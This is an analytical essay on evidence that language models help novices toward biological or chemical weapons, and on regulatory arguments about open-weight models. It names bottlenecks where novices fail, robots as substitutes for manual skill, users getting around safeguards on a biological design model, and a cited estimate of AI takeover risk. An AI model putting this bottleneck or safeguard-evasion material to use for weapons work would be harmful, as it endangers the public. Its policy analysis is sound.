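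Two regulators could have read these results correctly in February 2026 and reached opposite decisions. A regulator waiting for evidence would have left the models alone, since the interval includes 1, meaning no uplift. One who put the burden of proof on developers could have refused approval because the trial did not rule out an uplift of 2.6 times.

The trial also tested people without AI, and five of the 76 who had only the internet completed all three core tasks in eight weeks. METR reports that novices' ability had been a major point of disagreement and that the trial now provides a baseline. A real attacker would face further obstacles, because the trial supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and did not require participants to combine the tasks into one project.

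### Better answers without better results

In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger effect. Participants worked only on computers. Ten people with backgrounds such as English and philosophy answered written questions, sometimes with AI models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, did longer tasks of up to 13 hours. Most of them did just one task, either with AI models or with only the internet.

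Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate across eight sets of tasks, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio, which slightly overstates the change in accuracy. Average accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17% with AI, an increase by a factor of about three and a half. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts scored 22%.

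A regulator who was waiting for evidence and read only this study might have decided that there was now enough. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had reported a similar result in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recovering a virus as those with only the internet.

Both February results can be true, because a model helps less when people are already likely to succeed without it. In a quiz of questions that are hard to look up, perhaps 5% of people find the answer alone and 17% find it with a model, so the model more than triples the success rate. Now suppose a laboratory task requires a person to find the right procedure and then carry it out. Someone with eight weeks, a search engine and unlimited attempts may have an 80% chance of finding the procedure alone.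 If a model raises that to 95%, the final success rate rises by less than a fifth. These laboratory figures are invented, but they show how a model can greatly improve quiz scores and still add little to laboratory success.

One of Zhang and colleagues' tasks fits this explanation. They gave every participant the published paper describing the key method, and the advantage from AI disappeared. Novices scored 53% with the models and 58% without them. The researchers think that providing the paper changed the task from finding the right source to understanding it. This is weak evidence, since they also accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help. But if the explanation is right, much of the uplift in such studies comes from help with finding information, which an attacker with plenty of time might find without AI.

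Novices also have trouble making full use of models. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices who could consult several models scored 25%. Joe Torres, who helped run the laboratory trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A novice may spend a week on an error that an expert might notice before starting work.

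### Unskilled hands or bad advice

The laboratory result seemed to support the view that a lack of tacit knowledge, or practical know-how, will continue to hold amateurs back. The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made the fullest case for this in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), before today's chatbots existed. She studied the American and Soviet weapons programmes, among others, and argued that this knowledge passes mainly between people who work together and seldom through documents. Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that making a virus "is not as simple as introducing a DNA or RNA molecule into cells".

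Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think people overrate this barrier, because much of what an attacker needs to know can be put into words. They report that three models released in 2024 gave accurate guidance on recovering a live virus, and conclude that models can already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon. But they tested what the models wrote and did not have a novice try to follow it.

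The two sides predict different results from better models. If novices fail because they lack manual skill, even a model that gives perfect advice will help them only a little, but if they fail because the advice is wrong, their success rate should rise as models improve.

Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the laboratory trial to find out which it was. Working for SecureBio and RAND, they read the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for one of the core tasks, assembling DNA. Of the 60 people in the group who had requested materials for it, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly. Only 12 went on to succeed, which made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used both a combination of materials and a method that could have worked.

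The success rate at the hands-on step was therefore as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56). More people failed before this step than at it, and the models had often given them wrong advice. The 41% is probably too high for novices in general, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench.

By a rough calculation, better advice might have raised the AI group's success rate to 32%, about 1.8 times the internet group's 18%. This assumes that all 60 people would have made workable choices and that 41% of them would then have succeeded, which comes to about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group. The benefit on this one task would have been clear, but far smaller than the gains that Zhang and colleagues measured on computers.

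Other results from the trial also count against the simplest version of the tacit-knowledge argument. Growing cells requires sterile technique and a trained eye, so experts expected novices to struggle with it. But more than half of the novices with only the internet succeeded, perhaps because they could watch someone do it on video. The models helped least with assembling DNA, the core task that involves the most computer work.

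Robots may be able to do some of the physical work. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tasks that combine biology and programming, includes a laboratory test in which an OpenAI model wrote instructions for a liquid-handling robot, which then assembled DNA. Such robots are expensive and a supplier might ask questions, but an attacker who could use one would need less manual skill.

Tacit knowledge still seems to be a real barrier, since more than half of the people with workable choices failed even after the correction. The trial also left out the kind of tacit knowledge that Ouagrham-Gormley considers most important, which is how a group sets up a laboratory and keeps a long project going. But bad advice caused so many of the failures that it is risky to rely on novices' lack of skill to keep them harmless.

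### Models released since the trial

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle badly worded questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift. Their forecast is reasonable, but it is based on checking the models' advice. As of late November 2026, nobody appears to have published a controlled laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models.

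The closest evidence is a report about LabOS, a system developed by researchers at Princeton and Stanford. The user wears glasses with a camera and a display, and an AI model monitors the experiment and warns of mistakes as they happen. *천재의 시대는 끝나고 AI 장비의 시대가 온다* (2026), an OhmyNews article by a South Korean citizen journalist, reports that within a week, complete novices wearing the glasses produced data that one of the developers could not tell from an experienced researcher's. If this holds up, it is directly relevant to tacit knowledge, because the system corrects users' technique as well as answering their questions. But the article mentions no comparison group, and the claim comes from the system's developers.

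There is more evidence about what models can do by themselves, though it is uneven. The Hindustan Times reports that the latest models score between 55% and 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, about as well as teams of top virologists. The leading models also match or exceed experts on *ABC-Bench*.

AI models do worse when they have to decide what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked them to choose the next step. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41% of the scoring criteria. The scores are rough because there were only 20 tasks and one attempt at each. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and a one-sentence hint was often enough to show that they had the necessary knowledge. An expert is far more likely than a novice to know which hint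 to give, so these models may help experts more than novices.

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces another benchmark, with 100 routine tasks in reading raw laboratory data. It too tests the model without a human user.

Trials with experts have so far used written work. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, describes a trial in which biologists with PhDs planned a catastrophic biological scenario. They scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI help and 0.37 with only the internet, a statistically significant difference, though the judges considered none of the plans fully workable. In a 2024 OpenAI trial, experts gained more from GPT-4 than students did. Novices may therefore be the wrong people to test, but nobody seems to have measured experts' uplift in a laboratory.

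METR's post explains why the evidence lags so far behind the models. The laboratory trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four leading models came out while it was running. Righetti thinks staff who can organise such a trial are scarcer than money. He proposes running one about every six months and relying on quicker tests in between.

He limits this proposal to releases that a company can at least partly reverse, because the company could then tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial found a problem. Open-weight models don't meet that condition. Participants in the 2025 trial finished in August, and the results came out in February. If open-weight models lag by only the six months that Scott Alexander estimates, someone could already have released an equally capable one by the time the results came out.

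### Chemical weapons

There is much less evidence on chemical uplift than on biological uplift. No one appears to have published a controlled trial comparing chemical work done with and without a language model. Active Site says researchers could extend its method to other skills, including chemical synthesis.

The best-known study predates ChatGPT and used drug-design software rather than a chatbot. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and three colleagues reported that they had set their company's software to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours, it proposed 40,000 that met their criteria, including some known chemical warfare agents. The result alarmed many people because the company had never considered this kind of misuse.

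It provides little evidence about uplift, though. The researchers were experts in computational drug design, and they made none of the molecules, so the toxicity was only predicted. Existing poisons are also deadly enough that someone who wants to poison people doesn't need a new molecule.

The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo shows that making a chemical weapon takes more than knowing which molecule to make. In the early 1990s the group had trained chemists, tens of millions of dollars and a purpose-built factory, but it never produced its nerve agent on the scale it planned. It killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994. In March 1995 members released a hastily made, impure batch on the Tokyo subway by a crude method. Thirteen people died at the time and thousands sought treatment, a terrible toll but far lower than the group had hoped. The group also had trained scientists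 working on biological weapons, and those attempts failed completely.

Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed former members of Aum Shinrikyo for *Aum Shinrikyo: Insights Into How Terrorists Develop Biological and Chemical Weapons* (2011), a Center for a New American Security study. They concluded that chemical weapons were probably easier for such a group to make than biological ones, but that producing and spreading either took know-how the group had to acquire by trial and error.

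People draw opposite lessons about AI from Aum's history. One is that a lone novice with a chatbot probably won't get far, since a rich and determined group with chemists struggled for years. The other is that a modern group with the same people and money might do better, because some of Aum's problems were technical ones that a good adviser could help solve. The history supports both claims, so it is a better argument against panic about lone amateurs than against concern about organised groups.

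Official testing has not filled the gap. In May 2024 the UK AI Security Institute reported that several models answered more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training. By December 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models were far ahead of such experts in biology, and their chemistry performance was catching up fast. But a chemistry quiz has the same weakness as a virology quiz, and the institute has not published a chemical counterpart to its study of non-experts planning to recover a virus.

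Developers have published even less about chemical uplift. OpenAI rates biological and chemical capability as a single category, so the public can learn that a model has reached the "High" level without learning much about its chemical capability. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the company ran no chemical tests of its own because it prioritized biology. That priority makes sense, since a contagious agent could be much worse, but nobody has announced the kind of trial that a regulator waiting for measured chemical uplift would need.

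### Expert forecasts

When no one has run the necessary trial, a regulator can still ask experts to predict its result. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, published *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction. Respondents estimated, among other things, the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

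The median expert put the annual probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% when the experts were asked to assume that AI models did as well as a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Taken literally, the extra 1.2 percentage points amount to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year.

Most of the experts did not expect models to reach that level until after 2030, but SecureBio's tests indicated that o3 had already reached it in April 2025. By the experts' reasoning, the risk was already about five times the normal level when the survey came out.

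Experts also made the opposite mistake, overestimating what novices could do, especially with AI help. Before the laboratory trial, experts and superforecasters predicted that 27% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of those without it. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. METR reports that several people lowered their estimates of current risk because of these results.

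Experts thought that models would take years longer to match virologists than they did, and that help from a model would do more for a novice in the lab than it did. The first mistake makes the jump to 1.5% relevant sooner, while the second suggests that the jump was too big, so the two don't cancel out. Nobody can say how much too big it was, because the survey asked about epidemics, which also depend on how many people would attempt an attack and whether they could get materials.

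The forecasts are still more useful than the extinction estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor criticise, because researchers can check parts of the forecasters' reasoning within a year or two and have already checked some of it. The 1.5% figure is too uncertain to use in the two-period model as if it were a measurement. A regulator could more sensibly use the survey to decide which trial to fund next. The obvious candidate is a repeat of the Boston trial with 2026 models and a group of trained biologists.

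## The argument that general-purpose tools help with every hazard

Some opponents of regulation would still oppose regulating a new model even if a larger trial found that it clearly helps novices make biological weapons. They argue that a good tool helps with almost everything people do, including harmful things, and that society doesn't normally restrict tools for this reason.

### Paper and electric light

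A clear version of the argument appears in a comment on 1a3orn's *Propaganda or Science* (2023), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. The commenter, who supports open-source AI, thought their side would eventually lose if it kept saying AI is no use for making biological weapons. AI is getting better at many kinds of work, and the commenter saw no reason why weapons would be an exception. But they argued that weapon makers also need electric lighting, computers and paper, and that it would be unreasonable to ban paper because weapons laboratories use notebooks. They wanted evidence that AI is *relatively* more useful for making weapons than for doing things in general.

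This is a better argument than denying that models help, because a trial that finds uplift doesn't refute it. It also rests on the sound idea that a tool which makes everyone equally more effective should leave society better off, because people's useful work is worth far more than the harm a few of them cause.

### Substitutes and blockers

In the post, 1a3orn argued that anyone who wants to ban open-source models should have to show two things. Under the *principle of substitution*, they need evidence that the models provide, or will provide, information that people can't easily get elsewhere. Instructions for making gunpowder wouldn't count, because an encyclopedia has them too.

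Under the *blocker principle*, they also need evidence that lacking this information is a large part of what stops people from making weapons. The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb is probably getting refined uranium, so governments can control uranium without restricting physics textbooks. 1a3orn reasons that if missing knowledge makes up only 0.1% of the difficulty of making a biological weapon, a language model can remove only that 0.1%.

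1a3orn used these principles to review a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which argued that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to open-source. 1a3orn objected that the paper's biological evidence amounted to unpublished testing by Anthropic and one experiment without a control group. That criticism was fair in 2023, but the paper had not called for a ban on existing models, and 1a3orn conceded in the comments that the review should have paid more attention to the difference between current and future models.

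The principle of substitution is sensible, and some later evidence supports the suspicion behind it. When Zhang and colleagues gave all their participants the key published paper, the advantage from AI disappeared. But whether a search engine can replace a model depends on how capable the model is, and an index in SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* shows a clear rise in biological capability over successive generations of models.

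The blocker principle is sound too, but the percentages are misleading because they measure difficulty by the amount of work rather than by where people fail. Suppose a project takes 1,000 hours, and a chatbot can help with only one. If nine people in ten get that hour's work wrong and waste the rest, reliable advice would make success ten times as likely, even though it affects only 0.1% of the work. Something like this happened in the Boston laboratory trial, where more people went wrong in choosing materials and a method for assembling DNA than at the hands-on step that followed.

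### Measuring marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea of marginal risk into a procedure. To assess how much risk an open-weight model adds, they would have researchers work through six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Estimate how much risk exists without open-weight models.
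3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add risk beyond this.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They checked seven studies of different kinds of misuse and found that six had left out or only partly completed some of the steps. They said these gaps meant that the studies could not, by themselves, show an increase in risk, but not that the studies were wrong. On biological weapons, they noted that models can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but that the same information is already on the internet and a lack of it may not be the main barrier.

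They then worked through two cases themselves. The first was software that finds security flaws automatically. They judged the marginal risk to be low because attackers already had such tools, defenders could use the new models to find and fix flaws, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open-weight models. The second was fake sexual images of real people. Here the marginal risk was considerable because open-weight models made such images much easier for non-experts to produce, the models ran on ordinary laptops, and there was no good defence.

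These results count against the claim that a general-purpose tool helps with every hazard in the same way. Models with the same basic properties added little to one danger and a lot to another, so a regulator has to examine each hazard separately.

The low rating for hacking may also be out of date. It was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models wouldn't shift the balance much. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten in 2026 that AI had become very good at hacking, "maybe superhuman". Kapoor and colleagues had expected marginal risk to change as models and defences improved.

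They also say their procedure can't determine whether a model should be released, because it doesn't weigh the benefits of release or cover risks nobody has thought of.

### Three tests

The reader who brought up paper wanted to know whether AI helps weapon makers more than it helps everyone else. Another reader replied that the better comparison was between attackers and defenders. 1a3orn's post called for weighing added deaths against added benefits, and pointed out that the American anthrax attacks of 2001 killed five people, so faster cures for several cancers could be worth even a hundred such attacks. People often treat these as the same question, but they are three different tests:

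- *Relative help:* does the tool help hazardous work more than other work?
- *Attack and defence:* does the tool help attackers more than defenders, so that the expected harm from attacks rises?
- *Net harm:* does the harm that the tool adds exceed the benefit that it adds?

A tool that helps useful and hazardous work equally can leave society better or worse off, depending on how much harm an attack would do. Suppose, as an invented example, that a tool doubles the value of useful work from 100 to 200 a year and the yearly chance of an attack from 0.1% to 0.2%, after allowing for any help it gives defenders. If an attack does harm equal to 50,000, the added expected harm is 0.1% of that, or 50 a year, and society gains 50 a year overall. If an attack does harm equal to 200,000, the added expected harm is 200 a year and society loses 100 a year overall.

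The table adds two more hypothetical tools. One triples the chance of a fairly small attack, from 0.1% to 0.3%. The other doubles the chance of an attack but also improves medicine so much that an attack kills 80,000 people instead of 200,000.

| Tool | Added benefit | Added expected harm | Helps hazards more than other work? | Helps attack more than defence? | Adds more harm than benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
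| Doubles everything; an attack costs 50,000 | 100 | 50 | No | Yes | No |
| Doubles everything; an attack costs 200,000 | 100 | 200 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Raises benefits by half and triples the chance of an attack that costs 10,000 | 50 | 20 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Raises benefits by a fifth, doubles the chance of an attack and cuts its cost to 80,000 | 20 | −40 | Yes | No | No |

Only the net-harm test measures what a regulator ultimately cares about. The attack-and-defence test is a useful shortcut, because if a tool lowers the expected harm from attacks and also does other good, nobody needs to estimate how much other good it does. The relative-help test is the least useful of the three, because the only tool in the table that does more harm than good passes it, and two tools that do more good than harm fail it.

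There is a good reply on behalf of the paper argument. Suppose a tool multiplies both the benefits B and the chance of an attack p by the same factor k, and an attack costs L. Society then gains

(k − 1)·(B − p·L),

which is positive whenever the useful work was already worth more than the expected harm. In the example where society loses, attacks were already costing 200 a year on average, against benefits of 100, before anyone had the tool. The real world is surely not like that. If AI really did multiply everything by the same factor, banning it would be a mistake.

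But regulators can usually restrict a tool without banning it. In the case where society gains 50, a filter on hazardous requests might remove 5 of the added benefit and prevent 60% of the added harm. Society would then gain 95 − 20 = 75. Even a tool that is well worth having can be worth restricting a little, so a regulator has to compare the benefits that the restriction would remove with the harm it would prevent.

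### Help that multiplies

The idea of helping with everything equally is also unclear, because a tool that gives the same help with each step of a job gives a different amount of help with the whole job. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024) divides a biological attack into six steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and gives each one its own probability of success. If every step is necessary and the outcomes are independent, the chance of completing the attack is the product of those probabilities.

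Suppose a tool makes success 20% more likely at each of five required steps, for example by raising it from 50% to 60%. The chance of completing all five rises from about 3.1% to 7.8%, a factor of 1.2⁵, or about 2.5. For a job with one step, such as translating a letter, the factor is 1.2.

This can reverse the result of a cost-benefit comparison. The earlier example had benefits of 100 and a 0.1% chance of an attack that would do 50,000 in harm. If the tool multiplies both the benefits and the chance of an attack by 1.2, benefits rise by 20 and expected harm rises by 10. If the multiplier applies at each step, and the useful work has one step while the attack has five, benefits still rise by 20 but expected harm rises by about 74.

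However, useful projects are chains too. Developing a vaccine takes many steps, and failure at any of them can end the project. If the useful work in the example also has five steps, its value rises from 100 to about 249, and society has a net gain of about 74. The chain effect therefore favours long projects over short ones, whether they are harmful or not. It is a reason for concern about AI only to the extent that AI can help with more steps in attacks than in useful work, and nobody seems to have measured this.

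A step that the tool can't help with also remains a bottleneck. Suppose four of the five steps each have a 50% chance of success and the other, perhaps some difficult physical work, has a 1% chance that no chatbot can improve. Raising the four to 60% takes the overall chance from about 0.06% to 0.13%, and even perfect help with them couldn't take it above 1%. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* rates the physical steps as the hardest, so AI help with those would be more worrying than AI help with planning. Still, the overall chance of success doubled in this example, which could matter if the attack were bad enough. The Boston trial was too small to show how these effects balance out.

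### Regulating uses instead of models

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who helped develop the training method behind today's language models, thinks governments should regulate what people do with AI, not the models themselves. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) compares AI models to pen and paper. The law normally punishes the person who misuses a general-purpose tool, not its maker. He adds that a model is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another, and that it can't hurt anyone until somebody connects it to something.

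He also argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose device is safe. To prevent misuse, companies would have to keep the model itself from the public and offer only a narrow service. The few people inside the companies would still have the full model, and if AI becomes very powerful, this would give them dangerous power over everyone else. This is the most serious part of his case, because such a concentration of power could be as hard to reverse as the release of an open-weight model.

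Howard (2024), in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, makes the proposal more precise. *Release* means giving other people the model's parameters and code, while *deployment* means running a system that uses them. He would regulate deployment, including deployment inside the company that made the model, but not release. He points out that developers retrained the Chinese model Qwen 2 for about 0.03% of its original training time and got completely different answers about Taiwan and the Uyghurs. It would make little sense to hold the original developer responsible for answers that someone else can change with so little retraining.

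Howard's approach works well for hospitals, banks and employers, which operate in public and have something to lose, but badly for someone making a weapon in secret. That person deploys the model on a private computer, and making the weapon is already a crime. The threat of punishment also does little to deter an attacker who expects to die. The retraining example counts against Howard here because it shows an attacker could cheaply remove any safeguards the developer had put in.

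Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the consultancy Gladstone AI, raised a related objection before a Canadian parliamentary committee. According to the record on openparliament.ca, he said that some risks come "irreducibly" from the model. Nobody can list all the uses of a system like ChatGPT, so he thought that regulating one use after another would fail for the most extreme risks.

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) take a position between the two in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. They agree with Howard that regulators should normally target uses, since the same model can write children's stories and screen job applicants, uses that share almost no risks. Rules about technical features also encourage evasion. When the European Union restricted crops made with recombinant DNA, seed companies turned to causing random mutations with chemicals and radiation,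 a method that may be no safer.

But they would allow rules for the technology itself as a last resort, if three conditions hold. Regulating uses must be impractical, the risk must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits of the rule must outweigh its harms. They suggest that a pandemic made with the help of AI might qualify. The first condition seems to hold for a lone attacker with an open-weight model, since a regulator can't see how the model is used. The third is again the net-harm test, so even a regulator who starts from Howard's position has to compare harms with benefits.

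### The wrong layer

Dean Ball, an American policy writer who later advised the White House on AI, accepted in early 2024 that governments should guard against AI-assisted weapons but argued against doing so by regulating the models themselves. He said that software is a form of knowledge and spreads in ways governments can't easily control. Rules for the leading companies would achieve little, because the abilities of the best models soon become common. The French company Mistral had just matched an OpenAI model from 2022 with one about a quarter of its size. Terrorists would also ignore the rules, so a government serious about enforcing them would have to remove models, data and programming tools from the internet, which would require something like China's censorship system.

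Ball wanted governments to control the physical parts of the process instead. He suggested requiring companies that make DNA to order to screen their orders, requiring laboratories that run experiments for remote customers to check who those customers are, and controlling exports of DNA-making equipment. Howard's preferences are similar. He conceded that securing every machine that prints DNA would be a big job, but thought it would be much smaller and less invasive than restricting the world's computers.

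Much of this is right. Physical controls work whether an attacker learned from a chatbot, a textbook or a university course, and they interfere with far fewer people. If a physical step is the bottleneck, making it harder is also a good way to lower the chance of a successful attack.

These controls are incomplete. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, notes that screening of DNA orders does not bind the whole private market. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that screening against lists of known threats will probably miss some future designs made with AI. But it also finds weaknesses in the safeguards on models, since users have already got around the safeguards on one biological design model after its release. Controls on DNA also do not cover chemical weapons, which need separate controls on materials.

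The gaps are a reason to use more than one layer. If screening of DNA orders stops 90% of attempts and safeguards on AI models independently stop half, the two together let through 5%, instead of the 10% that screening alone would. The benefit would be smaller if the same people tended to get past both. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) agreed on the value of layered defences that include both measures.

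Ball's point about enforcement is harder to answer for open-weight models, particularly because China makes the best ones, according to Astral Codex Ten. An American rule could at most delay the spread of a capability. Still, rules for models bind developers, not terrorists, so they can work without terrorists' cooperation or a censored internet. Even a short delay could help if governments used it to close the gaps in physical controls.

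### Expecting deaths and not campaigning

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, expects far more damage from open-weight models than Howard or Ball do, yet he advises against campaigning to stop their release. He explained why in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), shortly after Anthropic said it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons.

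Greenblatt estimated that open-weight models with that ability would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year, in expectation, than if such models were available only through well-guarded services. Most of the expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like covid, which he says killed around 30 million people. He thinks open-weight models would raise the yearly chance of one by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would account for 30,000 deaths a year, so the rest presumably come from the increase above 0.1 points and from the possibility of worse pandemics. He calls the estimate quite uncertain because it depends heavily on how many at least slightly competent bioterrorists there are.

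He values each life at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubts that releasing a model's parameters adds that much more to the economy than offering the model through a service. If this were the whole comparison, open-weight release would fail the net-harm test.

His conclusion changes because of another danger, which is that AI systems could eventually take control from humans. He puts the chance of that at roughly 30%, and he expects about 20% of people to die from it and other AI risks. Open-weight models let researchers outside the big companies study how AI systems work and how to make them safe, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. He thinks these benefits would probably save more lives than the bioweapons would take.

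That conclusion is easy to reach with numbers this large. A fifth of the world's population is about 1.6 billion people, so open-weight release would offset a year of its expected deaths if it reduced the larger risk by one part in 16,000. Nobody could measure an effect that small, and release could just as easily increase the risk. Greenblatt acknowledges that open-weight models may also speed up the development of dangerous AI. One commenter objected that safety researchers had mostly used smaller open-weight models and barely touched the largest ones, so releasing the most capable models would do little for safety research. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was quite uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider estimates like his 30% too unreliable to guide policy.

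This uncertainty is why he doesn't campaign for release either. He describes release as paying "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain reduction in a later risk. He also thinks a campaign against release would be politically damaging, because open-weight models are popular. That seems right, given that Astral Codex Ten reports that Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Meta and more than a hundred other companies backed open-weight AI in an open letter in 2026, while most AI safety organisations stayed quietly neutral.

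Even before any attack, Greenblatt wants developers to test their models, keep their safety promises and remove dangerous virology data from training, which he guesses might cut the risk from an open-weight model by a factor of two or three. He thinks much better screening of DNA orders could remove most of the risk at this level of capability. He would probably turn against open-weight release once models could greatly speed up AI research, copy themselves and survive without human help, or help experts develop new biological weapons.

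Jeff Kaufman, who works at SecureBio, also values open-weight models but is less willing to accept the danger. In *Public Weights?*, he writes that leaving language models to a few cautious, heavily regulated organisations would be a massive loss of potential. But unless someone invents safeguards that users can't easily remove, he doesn't see how to avoid that outcome without accepting widespread destruction.

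## Whether these arguments prove too much

In the eleventh century, the theologian Anselm of Canterbury argued that God must exist. He defined God as a being so great that nobody can conceive of a greater one. He reasoned that a being that exists in reality is greater than one that exists only in the mind, so if God existed only in the mind, people could conceive of something greater, which contradicts the definition. A monk named Gaunilo replied that the same reasoning would prove the existence of an island so great that nobody can conceive of a greater one. Since there is no such island, something must be wrong with Anselm's argument.

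An argument *proves too much* if its reasoning, applied consistently, also leads to conclusions that people know to be false. Scott Alexander gives an example in "Proving Too Much", a 2013 essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. Someone argues that because no one can disprove God's existence, nobody should be an atheist. By the same reasoning, nobody should disbelieve in Bigfoot. Alexander likes this way of rebutting an argument because it can resolve a complicated dispute without a long search for the faulty step.

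But a critic who skips that search learns less. If two premises together lead to a false conclusion, either one of them is false or the argument needs an unstated premise, and the charge doesn't show which. Kant blamed Anselm's assumption that existence is a property that can make a thing greater, but philosophers still disagree about what is wrong with the argument. The charge also leaves open whether the original conclusion is true. Gaunilo, who was a monk, rejected Anselm's argument but still believed in God.

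People accused of proving too much can either repair their argument or accept the extra conclusion. Anselm answered that his argument for God's existence applied only to a being whose non-existence nobody can conceive, which is not true of an island. But if someone objects that an argument against eating meat would also rule out leather shoes, a vegan will accept that conclusion too. So the charge is only as strong as people's confidence that the extra conclusion is false.

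In the dispute over AI and weapons, the charge works against the simplest version of every position: the general-purpose argument, precaution and waiting.

### Fertiliser and synthetic DNA

The argument from paper and electric light has two premises:

1. Language models help people make weapons only because they help with nearly everything.
2. Governments should not restrict a tool that helps with harmful work only because it helps with nearly everything.
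3. So governments should not restrict language models on account of weapons.

Farmers all over the world use ammonium nitrate as a fertiliser, and mining companies use it for blasting. In 1995 an American extremist used it in a truck bomb that killed 168 people in Oklahoma City. Laboratories order synthetic DNA to develop drugs, vaccines and crops. *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warns that people could misuse it to cause harm. Both products help bad projects for the same reason they help good ones. If that were enough to exempt a tool from regulation, governments would have to drop their controls on both, which hardly anybody wants.

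Fertiliser and DNA are much less general than paper, as a defender might reply. But knives are about as general as tools get, and *Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) lists many rules about them. Airline passengers can't carry them into the cabin, many governments restrict switchblades, surgeons need a licence, and youth camps set age limits. American law even restricts some paper, making it a felony to possess the distinctive paper used for banknotes without permission.

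Governments leave ordinary paper alone because any rule that hindered weapon makers would hurt everybody else far more. The best way to repair the argument is to add this consideration to the second premise: governments should not restrict a general-purpose tool unless they can block much of its harmful use while leaving nearly all of its useful use alone. The repaired argument no longer leads to the false conclusion about fertiliser. It also no longer shows that language models should be free of rules, since that now depends on how well filters, testing or limits on release would work, and on whether they would prevent more harm than they cause.

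Coglianese and Crum accept much of what defenders of general-purpose tools say. They think uniform, detailed rules won't work for language models, because nobody can list all the uses in advance. But they conclude that governments should require developers and users to study and manage the risks themselves, an approach they call *management-based regulation*. So a person can believe that the variety of uses makes AI hard to regulate and still want governments to regulate it.

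### Paper, chemistry lessons and the internet

The simplest argument for precaution runs as follows:

1. Governments should forbid any technology that might cause serious harm until someone shows that it is safe.
2. Language models might help someone make a weapon, and nobody has shown that they are safe.
3. So governments should forbid language models.

The same first premise would have ruled out making paper, because no papermaker could have guaranteed that it would do no harm, and cheap paper later carried the pamphlets that inflamed Europe's religious wars. It would rule out teaching chemistry in schools, because a few students might use what they learn to make poisons or explosives. It would also have ruled out the internet, which has helped people commit fraud and find instructions for bombs. Sunstein's objection that every option carries some risk concerns the same premise, but these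 examples are easier to grasp.

The examples have a weakness, though, because people pick paper and the internet knowing that both turned out well, and a regulator who had to decide at the start didn't know that. A sensible rule for acting under uncertainty will sometimes restrict something harmless, just as most people who insure a house against fire never have one. Some supporters of precaution might also accept part of the odd conclusion, since the internet's early designers built in little security and a modest early requirement might have prevented a lot of trouble.

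Chemistry teaching is the better example because it doesn't depend on hindsight. People have known for centuries that chemists can make poisons, and they still teach chemistry. Anyone who thinks they are right to teach it has to reject the first premise.

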